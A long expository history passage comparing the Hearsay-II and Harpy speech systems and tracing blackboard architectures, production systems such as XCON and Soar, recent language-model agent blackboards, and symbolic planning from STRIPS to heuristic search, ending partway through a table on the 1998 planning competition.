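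The difference in computation is clearer. Hearsay-II needed three times as many instructions as Harpy in the official test, and Reddy puts its running time at 2 to 20 times Harpy's, but both systems were far below the limit of 300 million instructions. Hearsay-II met ARPA's targets for error and speed on the simpler grammar. It fell short most clearly on the number of speakers, because its builders had tested it on one man. Three months later it needed only 60 million instructions, so it was still improving quickly when the programme ended.

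No theorem influenced the outcome. HWIM, one of the losing systems, had a scheduling strategy with a proof that the first complete sentence it found would be the highest-rated one it could find. Harpy's beam search has no such guarantee. But the highest-rated sentence need not be the one the speaker said, and a search with this guarantee may have to examine many more alternatives.

### Where opportunism helped and where it hurt

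Hearsay-II's distinctive feature was its scheduler, and its builders tested how much it contributed. In one experiment they compared the normal system with a version that ran every triggered knowledge source in no particular order. The normal system got at least one word wrong in 29% of utterances, compared with 48% for the unscheduled version, and took less than half the processing time. In another experiment, the error rate was 33% when the system started from the most credible sequences anywhere in the utterance and 53% when it worked from left to right.

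These experiments compare Hearsay-II with weaker versions of itself, so they do not show that a program needs a scheduler. Harpy had none, worked strictly from left to right and did better than either version. The second result also depended on the size of the islands where the search started. Researchers at SRI and Bolt Beranek and Newman had found that starting from islands in the middle of a sentence was worse than some left-to-right methods. Erman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other groups starting from single words, whose ratings were unreliable. Hearsay-II also did worse when it started that way.

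Unreliable ratings caused more trouble at the lower levels. The first complete version of Hearsay-II, from January 1976, worked opportunistically throughout, passing each promising segment or syllable upwards as soon as it appeared. It got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The scheduler needed ratings that picked out the best evidence, and at these levels the ratings could not do so. Even at the word level, the program proposed only about 75% of the words spoken. A correct word typically ranked between fourth and fifth among about 20 competitors for the same stretch of time.

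The builders therefore redesigned Hearsay-II within months. The September version found all the segments first, then all the syllables, then a selection of words, and only then worked opportunistically. Erman and Lesser conclude that opportunistic control suits a problem only when the ratings are good enough to identify promising paths.

Erman and Lesser also found that monitoring the blackboard for relevant changes took about 4% of a run and scheduling took 5 to 7%, so neither explains why Hearsay-II was slower than Harpy. Using the blackboard for work that concerned only one module slowed the system much more. The grammar module at first wrote all its partial analyses there, and it ran about a hundred times faster once its programmers gave it a private data structure. Checking a single word against the sound took between ten and a hundred separate activations in the January version, but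 only one in the September version. Erman and Lesser decided that complete independence between modules was not worth the loss of speed.

Each of these changes made Hearsay-II a little more like Harpy. The module that checked words against the sound contained what Erman and colleagues called "a miniature version" of Harpy, with a separate small network for each word. By the time of the contest, the blackboard design used compiled knowledge at the lower levels and kept its flexible control for phrases and sentences.

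### Why Harpy won

Erman and colleagues find it difficult to determine exactly why Harpy was more accurate, but suggest a combination of three reasons. First, Harpy's compiled knowledge meant that following each path took so little computation that it could keep considering a path through several poorly matching segments. Hearsay-II had to drop alternatives earlier, so it was more likely to lose the right one. Second, Harpy had much better rules for the junctions between words, a difference they call an accident of the systems' histories. Third, Harpy's builders had debugged and tuned it far more thoroughly, because its structure was settled earlier and test runs took less computation. Hearsay-II was still undergoing major changes shortly before the deadline.

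The contest therefore did not test architecture alone. The obvious control would have been to give Hearsay-II the better junction rules and run it again. Erman and colleagues see no conceptual obstacle to this, but they do not report trying it.

Harpy's extra tuning was only partly an accident. A program that needs a third of the computation allows its builders to run three times as many experiments on the same machine, so it improves faster. That advantage follows from the architecture, even though it would not appear in a comparison of two finished systems. Compilation reduced the advantage somewhat, because a change to the grammar could require another 13 hours of computing.

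ARPA's choice of task also favoured Harpy. The small vocabulary and artificial grammar made it possible to write every permitted sentence into one network, and Harpy could return only sentences in that network. Hearsay-II's designers wanted it to respond sensibly when a speaker departed from the expected grammar, and it could build an interpretation from fragments when it failed to recognise a whole sentence. This ability counted for little under ARPA's targets. Some colleagues regarded the two systems as different kinds of program. *An Annotated Bibliography of Natural Language and Speech Understanding Systems* (Kender, 1977), compiled in the same department, placed Harpy under speech recognition and Hearsay-II under speech understanding.

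Erman and colleagues thought Harpy's structure was excellent for a simple, highly constrained language but doubted it would extend to harder ones. Its designers had to force every new kind of knowledge into a network, which grew very large as the language became more complex. Reddy did not expect this limit to be permanent. A version that kept most of the network on secondary storage already ran on a minicomputer with about the same speed and accuracy. Hearsay-II's supporters also hoped to benefit from new hardware, since independent modules ought to run well on many processors at once. In a simulation, an early version ran only four to six times faster this way, or fourteen times faster when the programmers turned off the locks that stopped modules from interfering with each other. By then a parallel version of Harpy was running faster than real time on several tasks, so new hardware gave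 Hearsay-II no special advantage.

Erman and colleagues conclude from their defeat that a program that deliberates over every step is useful while nobody knows a good procedure for the task. Once someone finds one, it is usually better to compile the procedure and run it directly. On this view, Hearsay-II was a tool for discovering how to understand speech, and it would become less necessary as it succeeded. Its record partly supports the idea. Its builders developed about 40 knowledge sources in three years, and the shared framework let them assemble the successful September version within months of the January failure. But Harpy's design came from Hearsay-I and Dragon, not from experiments with Hearsay-II.

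### Hand-built knowledge on both sides

People wrote the grammar, pronunciations and junction rules for both systems, and labelled each speaker's speech by hand to make the sound templates. Hearsay-II also used some probabilities that a program had estimated from hand-labelled recordings, while Harpy had discarded Dragon's transition probabilities. The contest therefore compared two ways of organising hand-built knowledge, although the computer scientist Richard Sutton later cited it as a victory for statistical methods. Harpy had the advantage because it could search more of the possibilities for the same money.

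Both Harpy, the winner, and Hearsay-II, the loser, became theories of the mind, so psychologists did not inherit only the designs that engineers rejected. Newell, whose study group had set the targets, later analysed Harpy as a model of how people understand speech. He expressed it as a production system, the kind of program he had turned to after the General Problem Solver. Erman and colleagues describe the analysis as speculative but thorough. Psychologists were borrowing from Hearsay-II at the same time.

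Work on the Hearsay-II speech system stopped at the end of 1976 because ARPA's five-year programme was over, so it is impossible to tell whether losing to Harpy would have ended the project by itself. Hearsay-II's builders still expected its blackboard design to spread, and by the end of the decade other groups had adapted it to interpret images, data from protein crystals and other kinds of signal.

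## Blackboards and production rules after 1976: products, mental models and a return

Hearsay-II's design spread, as its builders had expected. Over the next decade psychologists used the blackboard to explain reading, planning and consciousness, while engineers used it to interpret sonar and built general toolkits around it. Production systems also served both fields. Newell and Simon had adopted them as a theory of thought, and in 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using one to configure computers. Both designs had lost most of their standing in AI by the early 1990s, although nobody had proved a theorem against them or beaten them in a contest like the one Harpy won. In 2025 programmers working with language models began using the blackboard again.

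### Reading, planning and consciousness

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, published a model of reading in 1977 that borrowed openly from the Hearsay programs. Most models at the time passed information one way, from features to letters to words to meaning. But people identify a letter more accurately inside a word than on its own, which is hard to explain if word recognition starts only after letter recognition has finished. In Rumelhart's model, knowledge sources for letters, words, syntax and meaning all post hypotheses in a shared "message center", so a likely word can make an uncertain letter more plausible. In 1981, Rumelhart and James McClelland kept this two-way influence but replaced the message center with direct links between simple units.

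Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth applied the blackboard to planning in 1979. They asked people to think aloud while planning a day of errands in an imaginary town, with too many errands to finish in the time available. Their subjects revised their overall plans as they worked out details, rather than settling an outline first. Someone deciding the order of the morning's stops would notice that two shops stood close together and revise the whole route. The Hayes-Roths modelled this with a blackboard that held the plan itself, facts about the town, and decisions about what to think about next. Specialist modules wrote to whichever part they could improve.

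Bernard Baars changed the design more. In a 1988 book that credited Hearsay-II and similar programs, he proposed *global workspace theory*, in which the brain consists of specialised processors that work in parallel and unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. Hearsay-II's blackboard could hold many rival hypotheses at once, whereas Baars's workspace is a bottleneck. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later proposed that neurons with long connections form the workspace, which gave the theory predictions to test. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the best-known prediction. When a person notices a faint stimulus, activity across much of the cortex jumps to a sustained state after about 250 milliseconds, but when the person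 misses the stimulus, the activity dies away.

Dehaene and Naccache were commenting on a finding about a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported the finding in *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026). For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the internal activity pattern that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, it answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together, so several computations were using one shared representation. When the researchers deleted the most active patterns, Claude still wrote fluently, but its score on multi-step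 reasoning fell almost to zero.

This structure emerged in training without anyone designing it. Dehaene and Naccache accept many parallels with the brain but point out that a transformer, the type of network Claude uses, passes information forward through its layers and lacks the loops that sustain activity in the cortex. The shared patterns also occur in ordinary units that carry other information, whereas the theory predicts specialised workspace neurons.

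Whether a network with a built-in workspace uses it as global workspace theory requires depends on training. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) tested small networks in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The experimenters ask where the football is, but replace the first module's message with one from a different case, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores the message, the answer is "room". If it passes on an answer worked out elsewhere, the answer is "kitchen". If it looks Bill up in its own memory, as the theory requires, the answer is "hospital". He and Wu's main models answered "hospital" 97% of the time, but another model ignored the broadcast almost completely. Two more differed only in their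 training data, and one passed answers on while the other combined the message with its own memory.

### Sonar, toolkits and the cost of control

Engineers had meanwhile applied the blackboard to sonar. In 1973 Edward Feigenbaum, Penny Nii and their colleagues at Stanford began HASP, a program that identified ships and submarines from underwater microphone recordings. The levels of its blackboard ran from lines in the sound spectrum, through sources such as engines and propellers, up to vessels and fleets. Its knowledge sources were sets of if-then rules, so HASP combined the blackboard with production rules. Its builders reported that it did about as well as expert analysts in trials run by the MITRE Corporation, a defence research organisation.

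*Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective* (Nii, 1986) distinguishes programs like HASP, built around the knowledge for one problem, from "skeletal" systems, which supply only the framework. Nii's own AGE, from the late 1970s, was a skeletal toolkit. Barbara Hayes-Roth's BB1 followed in the mid-1980s and drew on her research on errand planning. It had a separate blackboard for decisions about what to do next, where special knowledge sources wrote and revised a strategy.

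BB1 addressed the *control problem*, which is how a blackboard system repeatedly chooses which module to run. Choosing takes time. Suppose 200 tasks are waiting, rating one takes a millisecond and running one takes 100 milliseconds. A scheduler that rates every task before each choice spends 200 milliseconds choosing for every 100 milliseconds of work. If it rates only the ten tasks that the last change affected, choosing takes 10 milliseconds, but the program must keep track of which tasks each change affects. Hearsay-II had kept this overhead low. BB1 could follow and explain more elaborate strategies, but it did more work on each choice.

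*The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems* (Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1989) reports that the researchers who met in Seattle in 1987 knew the complaints about blackboard systems. Some critics thought the systems too slow for real-time use, some thought them good only for prototypes, and some considered them "too slow to be useful at all". Alan Garvey answered with experiments on PROTEAN, a BB1 program for working out protein structure, in which reasoning about control saved more work than it added. A group at Boeing was considering special chips for blackboard functions. But the participants agreed that they had no accepted way to measure performance. Speech researchers had been able to compare error rates and instruction counts on the same task, whereas a buyer choosing a blackboard system in 1987 had to rely mostly on the builders' claims.

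### The production-system cycle

A production system keeps its current facts in a *working memory* and its knowledge in if-then rules. It repeats a cycle of three operations. It *matches* the rules against the facts, *selects* one match, and *fires* that rule, which changes the facts. These three rules are a toy version of the job DEC needed done:

- **Place:** if a board has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the board in it.
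- **Extend:** if a board has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet with one slot.
- **Cable:** if a disk drive has no cable and its controller board is in a slot, connect them.

At the start, boards A and B have no assigned slots, the only cabinet has one free slot, and A controls a disk drive with no cable. When several rules match, the system picks the match that uses the newest fact and breaks ties alphabetically.

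| Cycle | Matches | Selected | Change to working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place A; Place B | Place A | A has a slot; the cabinet is full |
| 2 | Extend for B; Cable A's drive | Cable | The drive has a cable |
| 3 | Extend for B | Extend | A second cabinet has a free slot |
| 4 | Place B | Place B | B has a slot; the second cabinet is full |
| 5 | None | – | The program stops |

No rule refers to another, and the programmer does not specify the order of the steps. This design appealed to psychologists because the system can respond to a new fact at any moment. It also lets a programmer add a rule without rewriting the others, at least in principle.

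Matching rules against facts takes most of the computing time. With 1,000 rules of three conditions each and 500 facts, a simple program makes 1.5 million comparisons on every cycle. Charles Forgy, a doctoral student at Carnegie-Mellon, noted that some systems spent over nine-tenths of their time on matching. Firing a rule changes only a few facts, so his *Rete* algorithm, from the late 1970s, stores earlier matches and processes only the changes. Many rules also share conditions, so it can test each shared condition once.

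In the example, Place and Extend both test for a board with no slot, so Rete keeps one list for both, containing A and B. When A gets its slot, Rete removes A from that list, adds it to the list of boards in slots, and checks only that new entry against the drives. It doesn't check B again until B changes. If a firing changes three facts in the larger system, comparing them with all 3,000 conditions takes 9,000 comparisons instead of 1.5 million, not counting the work of combining the results. But Rete needs extra memory to store partial matches.

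### R1 at Digital Equipment

DEC sold its VAX computers as parts that customers could combine almost freely. An order might lack a cable or include more boards than the cabinet could power, and technicians had to catch such mistakes by hand. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job before John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon started work on R1 in 1978. DEC began using R1 in 1980 under the name XCON. R1's rules usually contained enough knowledge to determine the next step, so it hardly ever had to undo a choice, and it avoided the General Problem Solver's trouble with subgoals.

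R1 had about 750 rules when it entered service and about 3,300 by late 1983. By 1987 it had 6,200, and Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that about half of them changed every year, mainly because DEC kept bringing out new products. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. They called the program's performance satisfactory but found it increasingly hard to change. Two DEC managers, Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, estimated in 1989 that XCON and its companion programs brought the company a net return of more than 40 million dollars a year. This was DEC's own figure, and the company had no comparable factory without the programs to check it against.

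The burden grew because the rules were less independent than they looked. In a 1991 article in AI Expert magazine, Daniel Corkill gives the example of two rules that together produce a loop, one counting the repetitions and the other stopping them. Neither is useful alone, and a programmer who edits one has to know about the other. Corkill thought that a blackboard's knowledge sources were easier to replace because each was large enough to do a whole piece of work. DEC responded to the burden by rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME, that made the order of steps explicit. This gave up some of the freedom that had distinguished rules from ordinary programs.

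Faster matching would not have solved this. In the mid-1990s Robert Doorenbos, also at Carnegie-Mellon, improved Rete until it could handle more than 100,000 rules, but programs had learned those rules themselves, whereas DEC had to pay people to write and check its rules. That cost counts as engineering selection, although a program's score at any one time does not reflect it.

### Why Lisp machines lost

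Most AI programmers of the period wrote in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers because it checks data types while the program runs. Engineers at MIT designed a computer that stored a type tag with every item of data and checked the tag in hardware while it did the arithmetic. From about 1980, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both founded by people from that project, sold such machines, some for around $100,000.

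Within a few years, mass-produced workstations with good Lisp compilers were fast enough for most customers and much cheaper than specialized Lisp machines. The market for those machines collapsed in 1987, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. The machines still worked as designed, but a small company could not improve its processor as fast as manufacturers that sold to a much broader market.

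Cheap hardware drove out the Lisp machine but gave production systems a larger market. XCON ran on DEC's own VAX computers. In 1985 NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote CLIPS, a rule system that uses Rete, in C because Lisp tools and hardware were expensive and Lisp worked poorly with other software. Blackboard systems were also moving toward conventional computers. Most of the toolkits at the 1987 workshop ran on sophisticated workstations, but Dodhiawala and colleagues also mention one that Joshua Levy had written in C for Unix.

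### What Soar and ACT-R kept

Psychologists had different reasons to keep production systems. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar in the early 1980s with rules, a working memory and Rete matching, but changed the selection step. All matching rules fire together and produce proposed actions and preferences among them, rather than acting directly. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar treats this as an *impasse* and sets up a subgoal to resolve it. It then stores the result as a new rule, a process called *chunking*, which prevents the same impasse next time. Newell took this as a model of how people turn deliberate problem solving into skill.

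Soar has also had practical uses. In 1997 a version with more than 5,000 rules flew American aircraft in a two-day military simulation and completed about 700 missions. Defence contractors still use Soar for simulated pilots and opponents, and researchers use it in robots. It has since gained separate memories for facts and past episodes, and a way to learn preferences from reward.

ACT-R, developed by John Anderson at Carnegie-Mellon, fires one rule at a time, typically every 50 milliseconds, and predicts how long people take and what mistakes they make. Its memory for facts shows how far the psychologist's requirements differ from an engineer's. Each fact has an *activation*, which depends on how recently and how often the person has used it:

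activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the seconds since each use. A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If the person also used it 4 seconds ago, the activation is ln(0.1 + 0.5), or about −0.5. Retrieval time is proportional to e raised to minus the activation. With a constant of one second, and ignoring the effects of context, the predicted times are 10 seconds and 1.7 seconds. Anderson needed a memory that slows down as facts age because people's memories do, but an engineer has no reason to build one.

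ACT-R's best-known product is the Cognitive Tutor, now sold by Carnegie Learning as MATHia. It compares each step of a student's algebra with rules for correct and mistaken moves. The RAND Corporation tested the algebra course in about 150 schools in seven states and found no gain in the first year, but a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations among high-school students in the second. The trial covered the textbook and teaching methods as well as the software, so the gain can't be attributed to the rules alone. Algebra suits hand-written rules far better than DEC's catalogue did, because algebra doesn't change every year.

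### Language-model agents around a blackboard

An agent, in current usage, is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, with instructions and tools. People who build programs with several agents have to work out how to share partial results among specialists, as Hearsay-II's builders did. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes the first blackboard system for language models. Its agents include a planner, a critic, a "cleaner" that deletes useless messages, and experts generated for each question. A control unit, also a language model, reads the blackboard and chooses which agent acts next.

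Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), at Google and the University of Massachusetts, gave the agents more freedom in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*. They divided large collections of data files among helper agents. A main agent posts a description of the data it needs, and each helper decides whether its files can contribute. In one case, three of eight helpers replied, and together they covered all the files the question required. The researchers mainly compared this system with a version in which the main agent assigned work to helpers by name.

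*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a blackboard to store strategies, failed tests and repairs while agents write programs for coding contests. A tree search chooses the next action. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removes the controller. The agents claim tasks from a shared queue and add findings and failed attempts to a shared log.

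| System | Task | Score | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhang's system | Six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics | 81.7% | 80.6% (ChatEval, a debate among agents) |
| Salemi's system, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three tests of finding and analysing data | 28.5% | 24.0% (work assigned by name) |
| ARIADNE | Contest programming, average of 16 settings | 29.7% | 17.7% (CodeSim, a fixed sequence of agents) |
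| Mao's system, two agents with GPT-6 Astra | Ten long tasks in a computer terminal | 85.0% | 71.7% (Codex, a single agent) |

The blackboard did better in every comparison, but its inventors ran them all, and the margins aren't equally meaningful, partly because ChatEval is a weak opponent. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs, none of them a blackboard, with a single agent on ten benchmarks. Five of the six did worse overall, including ChatEval, which trailed the single agent by 1.7 percentage points while using more than four times as many tokens (the units of text that language models read and write). In Han and Zhang's own results, one of their two models working alone and writing out its reasoning averaged 80.1%, only 1.6 points below the blackboard.

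Extra computation may explain part of Salemi and colleagues' gain, since the blackboard cost 1.8 times as much per question as assigning work by name. But its largest advantage came on astronomy questions that required searching 1,556 files, where it scored 18.0% against 8.5%. A main agent that lacks information about every file has good reason to ask for volunteers. ARIADNE's controller contributed only part of its gain. When Wei and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simple greedy rule, the score on one benchmark fell from 41.3% to 34.7%, still almost double CodeSim's 18.0%. The rest came from some combination of the blackboard, the generated tests and the repairs.

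Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence that the sharing itself matters. With GPT-6 Astra, two agents took 17 minutes on average and cost $13.65 per task, while a single agent took 27 minutes and cost $9.01. With Claude Opus 5.5, using two agents halved the time and slightly reduced the cost. When the experimenters removed the shared log and let the agents message each other directly, almost all the gain in speed disappeared. Accuracy fell by only about three points, so the log explains the speed better than it explains the accuracy. These results also come from only ten tasks, selected for their length. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software faults, two agents solved 63.7%, compared with 55.3% for a centrally managed system that cost the same.

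The control problem came back too. When Han and Zhang removed their control unit and let each agent decide whether to contribute, the agents contributed far too often. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, but the system used 18.8 million tokens instead of 5.1 million. Mao's system avoids the problem by letting only one agent claim each task, though its agents still have to read the log. Reading it accounted for 2 to 4% of the total cost with Claude Opus 5.5 and 8 to 18% with GPT-6 Astra.

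### What returned, and whether "abandoned" is the right word

All these systems revived shared memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, lists the blackboard first among six standard ways to coordinate agents. Its sample code resolves conflicts in favor of the entry with the higher confidence, a rule much like Hearsay-II's credibility ratings. Only some of the systems revived modules that select themselves. Salemi's helpers volunteer and Mao's agents claim their own work, but Han and Zhang's control unit picks the speakers, and *AgentsCAD* (2026), a system that corrects designs for 3D printing, runs its agents in a fixed order. Its designers chose a blackboard because it let them replace one language model without changing the others.

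*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) criticises blackboards as passive stores that agents must keep checking, and prefers Baars's workspace, which broadcasts its contents. The criticism fits some current software but not Hearsay-II, in which a new entry on the blackboard triggered the modules that could use it.

Hand-written knowledge has mostly not returned. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the rules that engineers once gathered from experts, which people could read and edit, with the knowledge implicit in a language model's weights, which is hard to change without retraining. This removes DEC's maintenance problem, but people can no longer look up why a program reached a conclusion. People still write the agents' roles and instructions, and *AgentsCAD* uses a geometric rule to find overhanging surfaces before any language model runs. Language models also let agents read one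 another's notes in ordinary English, whereas Hearsay-II's modules could cooperate only because its designers had agreed on a format for every level of the blackboard.

"Abandoned" describes Lisp machines well but is less accurate for production systems. Engineers stopped expecting a large enough set of hand-written rules to produce general intelligence, but companies still use rule engines descended from Rete, such as Drools, where staff need to read and change the rules themselves. Blackboards also stayed in use outside AI research. In the 1990s, the Hubble Space Telescope's operators replaced a rigid data-processing program with OPUS, a blackboard system that spread the work over several workstations and could adapt as requirements changed. In the Unreal Engine, game developers store what a computer-controlled character knows in a data structure called a Blackboard.

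## Symbolic planners from STRIPS to today

When the SRI group turned from neural networks to robots, it wrote a symbolic planner called STRIPS to work out what the robot should do. Planners built in 2026 still describe actions in nearly the same way as STRIPS, but its search method did not last. For many years researchers preferred partial-order planning, which resembles the way people plan, but in the 1990s most switched to methods that resemble human thought much less.

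### Preconditions, additions and deletions

*STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes the robot as a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with touch sensors, a range-finder and a television camera. It could roll between rooms and push large boxes. The camera shook so much that the group called the robot Shakey.

Cordell Green, also at SRI, had first tried to plan for the robot by pure logical deduction. His program needed a separate statement for everything an action left unchanged. If the robot crossed a room, the program might have to prove that a box was still where it had been. Researchers call this the *frame problem*.

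Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, avoided it with a convention. They described each action by its *preconditions*, which must be true before the robot can act, an *add list* of facts that become true, and a *delete list* of facts that stop being true. The program assumes that everything else stays as it was:

new state = (old state − delete list) + add list

Fikes and Nilsson later said this was arguably their main technical contribution, though they also called their solution to the frame problem vague and flawed. Other researchers took many years to define it precisely.

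STRIPS searched using means-ends analysis, which Fikes knew from Carnegie-Mellon, but it did not need the General Problem Solver's hand-written table of differences. It tried to prove that the goal was already true, found which facts the proof lacked, and looked for an action with those facts on its add list.

Shakey's actions often turned out differently from the plan, so the group also wrote a monitoring program. After each action, it checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the robot could go straight to the last step, then to the one before that, and so on. This let Shakey skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed.

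### When one goal undoes another

STRIPS chose actions without considering their delete lists, so it could pick one that supplied a missing fact but destroyed another that the plan needed. In the early 1970s, Gerald Sussman of MIT described a small example, now called the *Sussman anomaly*. Block C stands on block A, and A and B stand on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The robot can move only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on it.

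Moving A from the table onto B, for instance, requires A to be on the table and both A and B to be clear. The move adds "A is on B" and deletes "A is on the table" and "B is clear".

A planner that finishes one goal before starting the next needs five or seven moves, depending on which goal it starts with. If it starts with "A is on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C, which brings the total to five. If it starts with "B is on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, and needs seven. The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. To find it, the planner has to start on "A is on B", interrupt that to achieve "B is on C", and then finish "A is on B".

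### Partial-order planning

In their survey, Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) trace planning from STRIPS through Sussman's HACKER, which debugged its own faulty plans, to NOAH, a 1975 planner that left steps unordered. A *partial-order planner* adds steps to a plan and fixes their order only when needed. It also records a *causal link* for each precondition, showing which step supplies it.

On Sussman's problem, such a planner adds "A onto B" for one goal and "B onto C" for the other. The first of these needs A to be clear, so the planner adds "C to the table" and places it before "A onto B". Every other precondition is true at the start. The planner then looks for steps that could break a causal link:

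- "A onto B" deletes "B is clear", which "B onto C" needs, so "B onto C" must come first.
- "B onto C" deletes "C is clear", which "C to the table" needs, so "C to the table" must come first.

Only one order satisfies these constraints, and it is the three-move plan. The planner has found it without ever undoing a goal.

People often plan a day this way, leaving two errands in no particular order until they learn that one shop closes at noon. But in the Hayes-Roths' errand experiment, people went back and revised decisions they had already made, whereas a partial-order planner only adds to a plan, or switches to a different partial plan if it gets stuck.

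The method is also computationally attractive because one partial plan can stand for many sequences. Ten steps in no fixed order represent 3,628,800 sequences. But the plan grows as the search goes on. Howsam, Oates and Bercher (2026), in *Reviving Partial Order Causal Link (POCL) Planning*, show that in the worst case every pair of steps needs its own ordering constraint, which makes 45 constraints for ten steps and 4,950 for a hundred. They also measured a real partial-order planner in four domains (families of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions), and in each one the number of constraints grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A planner that searches through states of the world does not have this problem, because a description of where the blocks are does not grow with the number of moves.

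### How hard planning is

In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the program runs. "Complete" means that planning is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can decide all STRIPS problems in polynomial time. Even a problem with a short description can require an extremely long plan. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

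This result describes the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. A planner can solve any blocks problem by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Gupta and Nau proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (1992) that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method and most experts doubt that one exists. They found that the difficulty comes from deadlocks, roughly groups of blocks that stand in one another's way, and not from goals that undo each other, as in Sussman's example. Without deadlocks, a simple method that improves the position one move at a time finds the shortest plan. Sussman's example, the favourite one for justifying partial-order planning, was therefore a weak argument for it.

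Bylander's theorem was not a reason to abandon partial-order planning either, because it concerns the planning problem itself and so applies equally to every planner that can handle the full language.

### Three faster methods

Howsam and colleagues report that partial-order planning was the dominant approach until the early 1990s. Researchers had mostly taken its superiority for granted, but in 1994 Steven Minton, John Bresina and Mark Drummond warned that this superiority could depend critically on the search strategy and on the heuristics, the estimates that guide a search. Within a few years, three other methods had overtaken partial-order planning.

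The first was Graphplan, from 1995. It builds a graph with alternating layers of facts and actions, showing what could become true after each step. It also marks pairs of facts or actions that conflict. On Sussman's problem, "B onto C" and "C to the table" can't happen in the same step, because one deletes a fact that the other needs. Graphplan then searches the graph and either returns a plan with the fewest time steps or reports that none exists. Blum and Furst found in *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* that it outperformed both UCPOP, a popular partial-order planner, and the means-ends planner Prodigy.

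Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced the second method in a program called SATPLAN, which turns planning into a logic problem. The program creates a true-or-false variable for every fact and every action at each time step. Sussman's problem has 12 possible facts and 18 possible moves, so a three-move plan needs 48 variables for facts (at four points in time) and 54 for moves. The program then writes rules such as "if B moves onto C in step 2, C is clear just before step 2". A general-purpose solver looks for values that satisfy all the rules. It finds none for plans of one or two moves, so the program tries three and succeeds.

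The third method searches forward from the start state and needs an estimate, at each step, of which state is closest to the goal. Bonet and Geffner (2001) acknowledge in *Planning as heuristic search* that planning researchers had not favoured searching through states. Their planner, HSP, made this approach work by using the STRIPS description to estimate each state's distance to the goal automatically.

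### A heuristic from ignoring deletions

HSP ignores the facts that actions delete. In this *relaxed* problem, a fact stays true once it has become true, so achieving one goal cannot undo another. HSP then estimates how many actions it takes to make each fact true. The estimate is 0 for a fact that is true now. For any other fact, HSP looks at the actions that add it, finds the one whose preconditions have the lowest total estimate, and adds 1 to that total.

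At the start of Sussman's problem, B and C are clear, so putting B on C takes one move. Clearing A also takes one move, because C has to go to the table. A must be clear before it can move onto B, so putting A on B takes 1 + 1 = 2 moves. Adding the moves for the two goals gives an estimate of 3, which happens to be right.

HSP calculates this estimate for each state it could reach next. FF, a later planner by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel, instead finds a plan for the relaxed problem and counts its actions.

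| First move | HSP's estimate of moves left | Actions in a shortest relaxed plan | True number of moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B onto C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C onto B | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Both estimates correctly favour moving C to the table. They are just as helpful for the next two moves, so HSP can solve the problem by always taking the most promising move. After "B onto C", both estimates are too low because the relaxed problem still treats B as being on C after the robot lifts it off. After "C onto B", HSP's estimate is too high because it counts the removal of C twice, once for each goal, while FF's method counts it once.

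Theory helped make this practical. As *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) explains, Bylander also proved that a program can decide in polynomial time whether a relaxed problem has any plan, but that finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard. HSP and FF therefore use quick approximations of that plan's length.

### The competitions of 1998 and 2000

Planning researchers held their first international competition in 1998. *The AIPS-98 Planning Competition* (Long, Kautz and colleagues, 2000) describes its common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), as an important step, since every planner could now read the same problems. PDDL took its basic form of action from STRIPS. Four planners entered the STRIPS track, and none was a partial-order planner.

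| Planner | Method | Solved in round 1 (of 140) | Average seconds | Solved in round 2 (of 15) | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
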